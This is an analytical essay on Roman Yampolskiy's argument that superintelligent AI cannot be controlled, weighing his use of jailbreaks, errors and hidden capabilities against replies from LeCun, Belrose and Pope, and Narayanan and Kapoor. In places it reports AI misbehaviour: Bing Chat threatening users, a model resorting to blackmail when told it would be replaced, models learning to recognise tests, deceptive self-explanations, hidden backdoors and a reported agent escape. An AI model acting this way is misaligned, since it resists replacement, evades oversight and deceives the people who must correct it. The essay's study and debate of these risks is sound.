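# Roman Yampolskiy's reading of large language models as evidence that AI cannot be controlled

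## The impossibility thesis and where Yampolskiy says language models confirm it

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, where he founded and directs the Cyber Security Lab. He is best known for his impossibility thesis, the claim that no method can keep a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms all humans in all domains) under human control indefinitely.

Yampolskiy developed the impossibility thesis before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and he has since cited large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in support of it. Developers make these models by training a neural network on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then tuning it to act as an assistant or agent. The models fail often and in public, but nobody has a superintelligence to test. How much their failures reveal about a superintelligence depends first on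 what the thesis is and what it is based on.

### The argument in May 2022

Yampolskiy (2022) set out the case at length in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, six months before ChatGPT was released. He defined the control problem as how people can stay safely in charge while benefiting from an intelligence superior to their own. He considered the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and demanded certainty because where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". He conceded that easy cases exist, such as a fixed tic-tac-toe program, which anyone can check line by line and which is fully controllable.

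Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at the gym because it has judged that a workout would be good for the passenger. Each kind leaves more of the decision to the car than the one before. Yampolskiy claims that no arrangement on this spectrum guarantees both safety and control.

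Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. An AI ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it complies or refuses. Under delegated control the AI is in charge, so the human has no control, and the two arrangements in between trade some safety for some control. The paradox is sound but proves little, because no agent can satisfy a self-contradictory order, and a machine that ignored such orders and followed all the sensible ones would be under control for most practical purposes. His case depends much more on three limits to what people can know about a superintelligence.

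The first is unpredictability. Yampolskiy argues that even someone who knows a superintelligence's final goals cannot consistently foresee the specific actions it will take to reach them. A person who could foresee every decision could make the same decisions, and would then be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He adds that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. This is a large concession, because an overseer might need only to forecast the outcome, as a club chess player can know that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the next move.

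Yampolskiy uses "unexplainability" to mean that, for some decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and simple enough for a human to follow. The argument is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some possible minds have vastly more, so no person could hold a full picture of those minds.

Yampolskiy's case for unverifiability starts with human error. Mathematicians and programmers make mistakes when they check their work, so even a checked proof or program is only probably correct. He also cites Rice's theorem from the theory of computation, which says that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behavior. Safety researchers answer that they don't need to judge every possible program, because they can design one that they are able to verify. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but argues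 that such a design is unlikely to come first, because few people work on safety. A leading machine-learning conference draws over 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, he estimates, the first general AI would have at most about a 9% chance of coming from a design built for safety. This part of his argument is a forecast rather than a mathematical result, and money and policy could change the odds.

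Yampolskiy argues most plainly from these limits to uncontrollability in a later essay, *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), written with the lawyer Tam Hunt for the magazine *Nautilus*. They argue that overseers can control a system only if they can explain its choices, predict its next ones, and verify that their explanations and predictions are right. Overseers who can't explain or predict the system's choices have nothing reliable to verify. They also can't hand the job to a machine, according to the 2022 paper, because a machine overseer would have to be at least as intelligent as the system it oversees, and would itself need an overseer.

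He also says, in the University of Louisville's *Q&A*, that less capable agents have never stayed in charge of more capable ones indefinitely. In the 2022 paper he considers an apparent exception, that babies get far more intelligent adults to look after them, and answers that the babies are safe but not in control.

The paper ends by predicting that any future safety measure will prove inadequate and "eventually fail in some way". Language models can serve as evidence for this prediction, since each broken safety measure supports it. The word "eventually" makes the prediction hard to refute, because a measure that has held so far could still fail later. Language models play almost no part in the 2022 argument. The paper cites BERT, a Google language model from 2018, as one of several examples of recent progress in AI.

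### Guardrails, jailbreaks and other terms

The later argument uses four terms. Suppose a company puts a language model on its website as a cooking assistant and instructs it to discuss only food. The instruction is a guardrail, which is any training, filter or rule that should stop a model from producing forbidden output or taking forbidden actions. If a visitor asks for a "recipe" for passing a driving test and gets one, the visitor has found a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its guardrails should prevent. If the assistant recommends a cookbook that doesn't exist, that is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. If it can translate menus into Icelandic, which no one at the company had planned, it has an unexpected capability, one that developers did not design or foresee and find only by testing or use.

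### The *Time* essay and the talks of 2023

Yampolskiy began using language models in his public case on 27 February 2023, when *Time* published an essay he wrote with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. Microsoft had just opened Bing Chat, a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, to its first users. In *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever*, Barten and Yampolskiy (2023) write that within weeks the chatbot had threatened users, refused orders it called insulting, broken security in an attempt to save a child's life, and declared its love. They add that few people had expected this from a glorified autocomplete program.

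They then consider what would happen if researchers built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any cognitive task at human level. AI research is one of those tasks, so an AGI could improve AI, and each better version could build the next. They argue that no known method can change the goal of a system that improves itself, and that the system would resist the attempt because a new goal would interfere with its present one. More resources would help with any goal, and the AI could gain them by persuading people, making money or hacking computers. They imagine an AI given the task of developing a universal vaccine for a virus like COVID-19. It works out that fewer humans would mean fewer mutations, so it designs a vaccine that also causes infertility.

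Alignment, the effort to give AI systems human values, does not reassure them. They say that capability and controllability trade off against each other, a claim also made in the 2022 paper, and they ask whose values a company would choose. They cite a survey of 731 AI researchers in which nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely negative outcome" from human-level AI. They propose mild remedies: more people working on the problem than the roughly 100 at the time, serious consideration of international regulation, and a better-informed public.

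Bing Chat is less important to this argument than the opening suggests. Barten and Yampolskiy use it mainly to show that progress had outrun expectations, so AGI might be close. They treat current models as evidence about control in only one sentence, where they note that such models behave differently in practice from how training was intended to make them behave. A chatbot that threatens its users is better evidence that AGI is coming soon than that controlling it is impossible.

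On 26 May 2023, Yampolskiy discussed his critics' replies on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Roman Yampolskiy on Objections to AI Safety*. About ten minutes of the episode cover the impossibility results, and slightly more cover whether AI accidents will increase. In the *Nautilus* essay, published on 2 August, he and Hunt extended part of the thesis to existing systems. They called today's AI a "black box" and said that neither its makers nor the AI can explain why it produces a particular output. Their claim about prediction still concerned superintelligence, so they had applied only one of the three limits to present models. OpenAI had just committed 20% of its computing power to solving alignment within four years. Yampolskiy and Hunt applied the thesis to this project too, declaring that it could not succeed, and called for a pause.

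Yampolskiy (2023) presented *Future with AI*, a set of slides, to the Kentucky legislature in September. Under the heading "Present", he placed OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 between an old forecast by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and a prediction-site question about when AGI will arrive. A few slides later, a list of "Tools for Controllability" included explainability, predictability and verifiability. GPT-4 marks how far the technology had come, much as Bing Chat did in *Time*.

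### What the 2024 book contains

The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable* (2 February 2024) has a separate segment of about eight minutes on evidence that AI is uncontrollable, after a discussion of whether models can be used to explain other models. Yampolskiy's book, which most interviewers now start from, came out the same month.

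Yampolskiy's *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) has 264 pages and thirteen chapters, and no chapter title mentions language models. Six of the chapters, including those that argue the impossibility thesis, have clear forerunners in papers older than ChatGPT. The chapters on unpredictability, on unexplainability and incomprehensibility, and on uncontrollability match the titles of three papers he was already discussing in March 2021, in the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021). "Personal Universes" shares its title with a 2019 paper. "Accidents" covers the same subject as a 2019 article in which he forecast future AI failures from past ones, and "Skepticism" covers the same subject as his 2021 paper *AI Risk Skepticism*.

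His statements to the press before publication also repeat older text. The Independent's *There is no evidence that AI can be controlled, expert says* quotes him as saying that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both" and warning of "an almost guaranteed event with potential to cause an existential catastrophe". Both passages appear word for word in the 2022 paper. He may well have added examples from language models as he revised, most likely to the chapter on accidents, though a list of chapters cannot show how many. But the core reasoning was in place before ChatGPT and never needed language models as a premise, so they can only illustrate or confirm it.

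### From jailbreaks to agents, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, Yampolskiy made explicit that he sees large language models as confirming his thesis. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he cites their mistakes and jailbreaks as evidence that control has failed at every level of capability so far. He also allows that developers may do a good job with GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7, but holds that control would still fail later. He therefore counts failures as support for the thesis without counting success with any particular model against it.

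In 2025 he appeared on much larger general-interest shows, such as Joe Rogan's podcast and Steven Bartlett's *The Diary of a CEO*. By 2026 language models were acting on their own as agents, and his examples now included them. In *Roman Yampolskiy*, an episode of Into the Impossible, he tells the cosmologist Brian Keating he is amazed that intelligent people give an agent full access to their computers, email and bank accounts. He calls current systems a "weak form of AGI" and points to their new mathematical proofs. If that is right, the thesis no longer concerns a distant kind of machine. He asks for a halt to frontier development until someone solves control, which would be permanent if he is right that nobody can.

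In an interview with Nate Hagens for The Great Simplification on 1 September 2026, Yampolskiy asked outright for the permanent ban. He cited a new piece of evidence, an escape that summer involving OpenAI agents and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which he treats as confirmation of his 2012 prediction that AI would break out of any confinement. He also dismisses existing safety measures as "guardrails and blocks" that forbid a word or a topic, and says he knows of no proposed mechanism that would scale to superintelligence.

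### The 99.9% figure

Interviewers usually introduce Yampolskiy with his estimate of the chance that AGI kills everyone, which Fridman gave as "99.99 and many more nines percent". When asked on air for a probability over the next hundred years, Yampolskiy didn't give one. He compared a controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and asked what the chances were of creating "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs" and keeping it bug-free for a century.

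When Hagens asked on The Great Simplification in September 2026 whether the odds had changed, Yampolskiy said the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He explained that someone asked for the odds of building a perpetual motion machine would say zero, and that the nines do not each correspond to some property of a model. The number therefore restates his thesis, on the condition that someone builds a superintelligence. It is not a measurement, so a new jailbreak would not raise it. He has used quite different numbers in conversation. Hunt reports in Scientific American that Yampolskiy said safety work might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%.

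The figure also goes beyond the thesis, which is about control. Getting from loss of control to extinction requires the further assumption that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone. In 2022 Yampolskiy wrote that loss of control does not necessarily mean existential risk, only that people are no longer in charge. He told Hagens it would be a question of time before the system "decides to do something with us". That is a forecast of how a superintelligence would behave, and near-certainty about it is hard to reconcile with his own argument that nobody can predict what such a system will do.

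## Yampolskiy's case from jailbreaks, errors and hidden capabilities

Yampolskiy made his fullest case from language models in June 2024, in an interview of more than two hours on the Lex Fridman Podcast. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's leading model. Fridman raised objections throughout, partly, he said, to play devil's advocate, so Yampolskiy had to defend most steps of his argument. Yampolskiy had already developed one of the arguments, about hidden capabilities, in a paper. He has since repeated several of them to other interviewers.

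### Jailbreaks and the fence

Yampolskiy told Fridman he thought someone had got every large language model to do something its developers didn't intend. This sets a low bar for failure, since one user succeeding once is enough, even if the result is harmless. It also makes the claim hard to dispute, because a developer would have to show that no one had found a working jailbreak.

Yampolskiy attributes the record to an imbalance between attack and defence. Developers have to block every route to forbidden behaviour, across a surface he calls infinite, while an attacker needs only one gap. He compares a guardrail to a fence, which a determined person can tunnel under, climb over or walk around. He accepts that defenders can keep up for a while, but thinks the attacker eventually becomes too clever for them.

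Fridman asked whether safety researchers could anticipate attacks as computer security experts do. Yampolskiy agreed that computer security works well enough in places, since banks, casinos and Bitcoin all survive, but said it allows for recovery. Someone whose account is hacked gets a new password and a new credit card, whereas humanity can't be replaced. He therefore asks for 100% safety, indefinitely, though a bank can operate with less.

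In a jailbreak, a user attacks the model and gets what he asked for, so the developer loses control to him. Yampolskiy fears a superintelligence that is itself the attacker, with people defending against it. The best argument linking the two is that if well-funded companies can't keep out amateurs, they are unlikely to contain a system that can outthink them. That is a fair inference about how strong the barriers are, but a jailbreak gives no reason to think that a model would try to get out by itself, so Yampolskiy needs other evidence for that.

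Yampolskiy also thinks developers build guardrails in the wrong place. In April 2026 he told the hosts of Triggernometry (2026), a British interview podcast, that safety research had not gone beyond "filters and bans", which act on a model's output without changing the model. He made the same point to Geoff Nielson on the podcast Digital Disruption, soon after his appearance with Joe Rogan. If developers find that a model lies, he said, they can have a second AI find and delete the lies. He called this beneficial but "lipstick on a pig", because the model itself is still unaligned.

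This description is too sweeping, because developers also train models to refuse requests, and that training changes the model itself. In the Triggernometry interview, Yampolskiy himself described developers modifying any model that fails a test. His better objection, that such training may teach a model to pass tests, belongs with his argument about what testing can find.

### Accidents in proportion to capability

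Fridman first objected that getting a chatbot to do something unintended is far from hurting billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that today's systems can cause only limited damage when control of them fails. If developers build a system that can affect all of humanity, he said, "the damage is proportionate".

He draws this pattern from his published collection of AI failures, which he stopped adding to because there were too many. A tic-tac-toe program fails by losing a game it should have drawn, a spellchecker by misspelling a word, and an email filter by sending the wrong message to spam.

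These examples show that a system's capabilities set an upper limit on the damage its failures can do, but not that failures usually come close to that limit. A language model that can write malicious software may still fail mostly by getting dates wrong. The pattern gives good reason to expect that a superintelligence's worst failure would do enormous damage, but it doesn't show how likely that failure is. To conclude that it is nearly certain, Yampolskiy adds that every system eventually fails and that a superintelligence would allow no second attempt.

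Fridman also said that he had seen no AI system do significant damage, and that a dramatic accident would lead governments to regulate and engineers to build defences. Yampolskiy accepted that no accident had killed a billion people, but he thinks smaller accidents work like vaccines, getting society used to AI accidents. If an AI killed 12 people, he said, others would point out that smoking kills more, and development would go on. He told Nielson on Digital Disruption that none of the failures in his collection had made any difference.

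Yampolskiy draws an analogy with cars. If someone introduced them today and announced how many people they would kill each year, he argues, nobody would approve them, and people accept the deaths only because cars spread slowly. He put the toll at 100,000 Americans a year, while Fridman put it at 30,000 to 40,000. Fridman answered that it matters how people die, since the public tolerates crashes because cars are useful but might react very differently if an AI system murdered someone.

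The vaccine argument is a prediction about people and has no bearing on whether control is technically possible. It matters because it undercuts the hope that society might learn from small failures and stop in time. The evidence for it is weak, because misspelled words and misfiled emails are too trivial to show how governments would respond to an accident that killed many people.

Fridman suggested weighing AI's benefits against its harms, as policymakers do with cars. Yampolskiy replied that this would require data on the harms, which policymakers can't have if he is right that advanced AI is unpredictable. In his view, developers would be experimenting on 8 billion people who cannot give informed consent, because nobody can tell them what they would be consenting to. He also pointed out that the makers of word processors and tax programs ask users to sign away any right to sue, and he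 sees no reason to expect better from far more complex systems that face hostile users.

Hallucinations, perhaps the best-known errors of language models, do not come up in Yampolskiy's interviews with Fridman, Nielson or Triggernometry. His closest remark, made to Fridman in June 2024, is that models will lie if a pleasing answer earns them more reward, without any long-term plan behind the lie. That remark concerns what training rewards, while a hallucination can occur simply because a model lacks the right information. Hallucinations would still count among the mistakes he has in mind, most of them small.

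### Capabilities that testers don't look for

Fridman read out a statement by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that people build AI and therefore control its risks. Yampolskiy said this was true of older systems, whose rules programmers wrote by hand. He said the developers of a language model choose some settings, supply data and computing power, and let it grow like a plant. They find out what it can do only by testing it afterwards. He estimated that a model might take six months to train and another two or three years to understand even at a basic level. On Triggernometry he compared the work to studying a new species from an island without yet knowing whether it is poisonous.

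He had set out this argument a year before the Fridman interview. Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that nobody can reliably foresee some of the capabilities of advanced AI before they appear. The journal *AI and Ethics* accepted a revised version the following January, and there Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, gave the same formal definition. Let *I* be the inputs that a system *A* can receive, *O* its possible outputs, and *U* the part of *O* that contains its potential advanced capabilities. Monitorability is then a mapping:

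*M*(*A*): *I* → *P*(*U*)

*P*(*U*) is the set of all combinations of those capabilities. For any input, a monitor has to predict which combination might result. With 20 possible capabilities there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Monitorability is high only if the predictions are accurate for every input.

Few complex systems would meet that standard, and Yampolskiy doesn't derive a theorem from it. Instead, he lists obstacles and concludes that accurate monitoring is "likely to be impossible". Some are practical, such as training runs that finish faster than anyone can test the results. The most rigorous comes from Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that someone who trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can hide a backdoor in it. With a secret key, that person can alter any input slightly and change the model's answer. In the strongest version,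 even an inspector with full access to the code can't tell the model from one without a backdoor. So some dangerous properties can escape inspection, at least when someone hides them deliberately.

His main example from language models is GPT-4, which learned to program and play chess although its developers had not explicitly trained it to do either. He also quotes Ganguli and colleagues, who warned in 2022 that a capability may stay unknown until someone happens to type an input that reveals it. Critics had objected that such abilities don't appear suddenly, because smaller models already have weaker versions of them. Yampolskiy answers that this doesn't help with capabilities that nobody tests for. He is right, but his argument then no longer depends on sudden jumps, since an ability can grow smoothly and predictably and still go unnoticed. Elsewhere in the paper he says that emergent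 properties cannot be detected in advance "by definition", which makes the claim true because of how he defines "emergent".

Yampolskiy concedes that general trends follow scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training to its performance, and that the development of specific capabilities "may be possible to predict". He also says that narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, may be easier to monitor. The concession was already in the 2023 version of the paper. He can still claim that developers will fail to predict some capabilities, which is very likely true. But his larger thesis also requires that they miss a capability that matters for control, and that they don't discover it until it is too late.

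Fridman objected that GPT-4 seemed "very controllable" to him, and he could not see how a hidden ability could be vastly more dangerous than the known ones. Yampolskiy compared the model to a savant who can multiply 20-digit numbers in his head, an ability you could miss in conversation because you have to know to ask about it. The comparison shows that hidden abilities can exist, but it does not address Fridman's doubt about how dangerous they could be. Yampolskiy himself said that what remained undiscovered in GPT-4 might be trivial.

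Fridman argued that progress is gradual, so developers who work with one model can foresee the kinds of danger the next will bring. Yampolskiy asked him to imagine that GPT-4 had reached human level and that GPT-5 trained for nine months from there. It might become superintelligent after two months and be dangerous before anyone tested it. GPT-5 has since come out without such a jump, though he offered the story only as a hypothetical. Yampolskiy said he would accept a training run if developers could correctly list beforehand every capability the model would have. Fridman was asking for much less, a rough idea of the dangers in time to prepare. Yampolskiy replied that a general system can go on learning after its release, like a child, and become dangerous later.

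Testing is also limited because a model may behave differently when someone is watching. Yampolskiy told Fridman that a test can reveal that a model lies, but no test can rule out a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. By 2026 he thought the warning signs had appeared. The Triggernometry hosts brought up an experiment in which testers told a model that they would replace it and gave it compromising information about an engineer. The model sometimes resorted to blackmail. Yampolskiy attributed such behaviour to selection, because developers delete or retrain the models that fail their tests, and the models that remain are those that pass, including any that have learned to recognise a test.

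Unlike a jailbreak, the blackmail shows a model acting against people's wishes without a user pushing it to. Testing also worked in this case, since the testers caught the blackmail. Passing a test is still some evidence of safety as long as a safe model is more likely to pass than a deceptive one. The selection Yampolskiy describes would narrow that difference, and a deceptive model that recognised every test could remove it.

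### Explanations too large to grasp

If tests can't show what a model will do, developers might look inside it. Yampolskiy told Fridman that researchers were making progress and could say which parts of a network respond to which inputs. But he argues that large models are still subject to a limit he had earlier called unexplainability, because the only completely true explanation of a model is the model itself. Examining a trillion connections at one per second would take a person about 32,000 years. A short explanation leaves things out, as would a list of the top ten reasons why someone lost a job.

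On Into the Impossible, Brian Keating raised an objection with Yampolskiy, attributing it to the physicist David Deutsch. The objection is that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained, so AI can't be permanently beyond them. Yampolskiy agreed that in theory an average person with pencil, paper and infinite time could probably work out everything. But he said that in practice nobody could check a mathematical proof a billion pages long, or react in time to a mind like a human's but a billion times faster.

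Fridman wondered whether explaining the important parts might be enough, for example by asking a system for the worst ways it could hurt people and getting an honest answer. Yampolskiy said only that any safety work seemed a good idea at present. He had made a stronger point a little earlier, when he agreed that a system's explanation of itself could be deceptive and might even mislead different listeners in different ways. The system's honesty is therefore as much a problem as its size. Engineers often rely on incomplete explanations of complicated machines, and an overseer of an AI could do the same if the explanation never left out the dangerous part.

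He also thinks it would be dangerous to succeed in explaining these models, because if researchers could turn a network's billions of numbers into readable code, the system could use that code to improve itself. In a footnote, he even suggests that unexplainability may be useful because it slows progress. This is an awkward position, since he also counts opacity as one reason control fails.

### A billion decisions a second

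Yampolskiy told Fridman that he had suggested using mathematical proof to verify AI systems in a 2011 paper, and had later realised that this could get to 99.9% and beyond but never to 100%. Programmers don't know how to verify software that rewrites itself, or how to prove facts about the physical world, such as whether a person is happy. Yampolskiy also brought up *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others for AI with safety guarantees close to proof. When Fridman asked where it fell short, Yampolskiy called it wonderful research but no permanent solution, because a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will still run into trouble.

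A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the system would make about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions. If it got 99.9% of them right, it would fail a million times a second. To expect fewer than one failure in the century, its developers would need a failure rate below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ per decision. At that rate, if failures were independent, the chance of a century without any would be only about 37%. For a 99% chance, the rate would have to be about a hundred times lower. No one could confirm such rates by testing, since it would take around a century of operation to see one failure.

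The calculation assumes that each decision carries its own independent risk of failure, but a computer's decisions aren't independent. A calculator that adds correctly doesn't run a new risk of error with each sum, because it either has a fault or it doesn't. If failures come in clusters of 1,000 on average, there will be one separate incident for every 1,000 failures. Clustering can also make an incident worse, because a shared flaw could make many copies of a model fail at once.

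Few failures would be catastrophic. At 99.9% reliability, the expected number of catastrophes over the century stays below one only if fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁶ failures are catastrophic. That share is tiny, but most of the billion decisions made each second would be as minor as choosing a word, and a disaster would usually require many of them to go wrong together without anyone stepping in. The calculation shows that perfection is unattainable, but concluding that catastrophe is likely would also require an estimate of how failures cluster and how many of them do serious harm.

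Yampolskiy demands that AI stay safe "indefinitely", so it matters whether the risk stays constant. Any fixed yearly risk, however small, makes failure practically certain eventually, but a falling risk need not. If the chance of disaster were 1% in the first year and halved each year after, the total would always stay below 2%. Yampolskiy doesn't expect the risk to fall like this, because AI systems will keep improving and changing themselves. He told Nielson on Digital Disruption that even a friendly system could later turn malevolent because of new data, human tampering or a cosmic ray hitting its hardware.

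He also doubts that safety research can keep up. He told Fridman that a model improves with ten times as much computing power, but that giving ten times as much money to a safety non-profit like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doesn't make AI ten times safer. He could name ten breakthrough papers in machine learning but would struggle to name ten equally important ones in safety. The forecast of a risk that never falls depends more on this judgement of the field, which he made in 2024, than on the arithmetic.

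## Researchers who read the same failures differently

In September 2026, Nate Hagens asked Yampolskiy on The Great Simplification how other professionals had received his work. Yampolskiy answered, "There is no really counterargument so far." He said some people call his claim obvious, since everyone knows that no software is safe, while others agree but expect AI to help them make AI safe when the time comes.

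Both replies have more careful defenders than Yampolskiy suggests, and he left out others. Few of these researchers were writing about him, but most were considering the same chatbots and jailbreaks, and several accept much of what he says about current models.

### LeCun on who builds AI

Yampolskiy has argued directly with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called LeCun a "Facebook buddy" and said he enjoyed their little debates. Fridman read him a tweet in which LeCun wrote that people control AI's risks because they build it, and that open research and open-source software are the best ways to understand and reduce those risks. The part Fridman read doesn't mention Yampolskiy or any other opponent.

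Yampolskiy replies that developers grow a model and find out afterwards what it can do. This answers only part of LeCun's argument, because developers still choose what to train and whether to release it. The reply does weaken LeCun's conclusion, since people who don't know what a system can do may not know which risks they need to control.

Yampolskiy said LeCun was "completely right" about open source historically, since a community tests and debugs open software. He thinks this changes when the software is an agent, because publishing it could put a weapon in the hands of psychopaths. Fridman objected that current systems are nothing like nuclear weapons, and that openness lets people study how they go wrong while the danger is low. Yampolskiy answered that after three harmless releases, people would publish the fourth model as a matter of course. This worry about complacency applies to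 closed models too.

Another of LeCun's arguments bears more directly on language models as evidence. In 2023 he discussed a proposed six-month pause in AI development with the computer scientist Andrew Ng. According to *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he agreed that making AI systems controllable, factual and non-toxic was a real problem. But he thought that assuming future systems would follow the same blueprint as ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed a lack of imagination, and he expected new ideas to make them "much more controllable". If he is right, a jailbroken chatbot reveals a fault in one design but is weak evidence about a superintelligence built on another.

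LeCun described his preferred design in a talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. The system would learn how the world works from sensory input such as video, keep a consistent memory, and plan its actions "so as to fulfill an objective". Yampolskiy's argument still applies to this design. The AI in his and Barten's vaccine story also plans towards an objective, and disaster follows because the objective leaves something out. LeCun told Ng that the remaining problem would be to design objectives aligned with human values, which Yampolskiy thinks nobody can do for a superintelligence.

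Fridman suggested that LeCun believes in a ceiling on what AI can do, and Yampolskiy replied that a ceiling might still be far above human level. LeCun doesn't seem to disagree, since a commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". Yet the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) records that he has called fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous". His confidence must therefore come from what he expects of future designs, which nobody has yet tested above human level.

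LeCun underestimated language models. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* opens with his view that they are not the way to superhuman intelligence. They have since produced new mathematical proofs and begun to work as agents. They are now capable enough that their failures matter even if another design replaces them.

### Belrose and Pope on who controls a jailbroken model

In late 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published the essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to Steven Byrnes, a more pessimistic safety researcher who replied in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

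Belrose and Pope's main reason is that developers can read and change every number in the network, and training adjusts those numbers directly to improve the output. Nobody can do that to a human brain. Developers also choose what an AI sees and can repeat an experiment on it many times. Belrose and Pope therefore call AI a "white box", while Yampolskiy and Hunt had called it a "black box" a few months earlier. The labels are compatible because "white box" refers to access and "black box" to a lack of understanding, and developers can change the numbers without knowing what any of them does.

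The disagreement is over whether access is enough. Training works by correcting mistakes, so developers have to notice the mistakes and survive them. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a reply by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if developers get a powerful enough AI wrong, they die and cannot retrain it.

Belrose and Pope also wrote that it makes no sense to cite jailbreaks as a sign that AI is hard to control, "because jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method". They attributed the argument they were rejecting only to "some people", but Yampolskiy put a version of it to Fridman the following June. On their reading, a jailbroken model is obeying its user. When a visitor gets a cooking assistant to explain how to pass a driving test, the assistant is following the visitor's instruction, so a human is still in control, though not the one who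 built the model.

Sam Marks, another safety researcher, objected in a comment under Byrnes's post. A developer may want a model that never says anything racist, whatever the input. If a little pressure gets the model to say something racist, Marks argued, the developer has failed at alignment even though the attacker has succeeded. He suspected that part of the cause was a tendency left over from early training, such as continuing a text the way a web page might. If so, some jailbreaks work by triggering that tendency, and "obeying the user" describes them poorly. Another commenter defended the post, arguing that a human has to carry out the jailbreak.

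Nobody in this exchange disputes that a determined user can get past a restriction, which is serious if the restriction concerns weapons. But Belrose and Pope are right that the model is still under human direction when that happens.

The essay also covers superhuman AI, which its authors expect to remain "much more controllable than humans" for the foreseeable future. They argue that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, so the process can go on indefinitely. This argument is a fuller version of the second reply Yampolskiy told Hagens he hears.

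Ryan Greenblatt, also a safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that this works only if each generation can make sure the next is aligned in a strong sense. Developers might achieve something weaker, with safeguards and monitoring that stop an untrustworthy AI from causing a catastrophe while it works for them. He imagined a case in which every AI smarter than humans is secretly hostile but waits to act until it gets tasks that are extremely hard for people to check. The safeguards would work until then and fail afterward. He still thought this weaker control would be very useful, because the AIs could do a great deal of safety research in the meantime.

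Even the strong version has to be very reliable. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its alignment and nobody could repair a failure, alignment would have about a 61% chance of lasting 50 generations. The process could continue indefinitely only if the handover kept getting safer, or if people could catch a bad generation and go back to a good one.

Belrose replied to Byrnes in the comments, speaking for herself. She "flatly" denied that the argument depends on future AI resembling a language model, and wrote that it holds wherever developers align a system by adjusting its network directly. Byrnes had in mind an AI that keeps learning as a brain does. Even reading the morning newspaper would make it a slightly different system, which would put all earlier experiments on it in question. Belrose answered that developers could include the learning in their experiments by letting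 the AI learn in various environments and watching what happens. She added that they could also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in human language, or restore an earlier version.

No employer has such powers over an employee. But these powers depend on the AI staying where developers can reach it and on its explanations being honest. The experiments would also cover only the environments someone thought to try, so Yampolskiy's objection that testers can't look for what they haven't imagined would still apply.

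### Narayanan and Kapoor on safety outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of guardrails than Belrose and Pope, but their conclusion is almost the opposite of Yampolskiy's. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) doesn't mention him, though in one respect it goes further than he does. If testers ask whether someone can misuse a model, Narayanan and Kapoor write, "the answer is always yes". That would be true even of a model that nobody could jailbreak.

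Narayanan and Kapoor explain this with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the model that wrote the email is never given. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails. Disinformation raises the same difficulty. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A model that never stated a falsehood could still summarise true stories for someone who then added the misleading context.

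They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the point where an attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A company that runs a model can also review an account's activity, since it can infer a user's purpose better from hundreds of requests than from one. They think testers should use a model to build realistic attacks, so that defenders get early warning, instead of trying to certify it as safe.

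Narayanan and Kapoor regard jailbreaks as "potentially fixable", while Yampolskiy expects that attackers will always find another gap. This disagreement hardly affects Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they don't rely on guardrails to prevent misuse. Nobody has built a computer that criminals can't use, and people protect themselves from computer crime in other ways.

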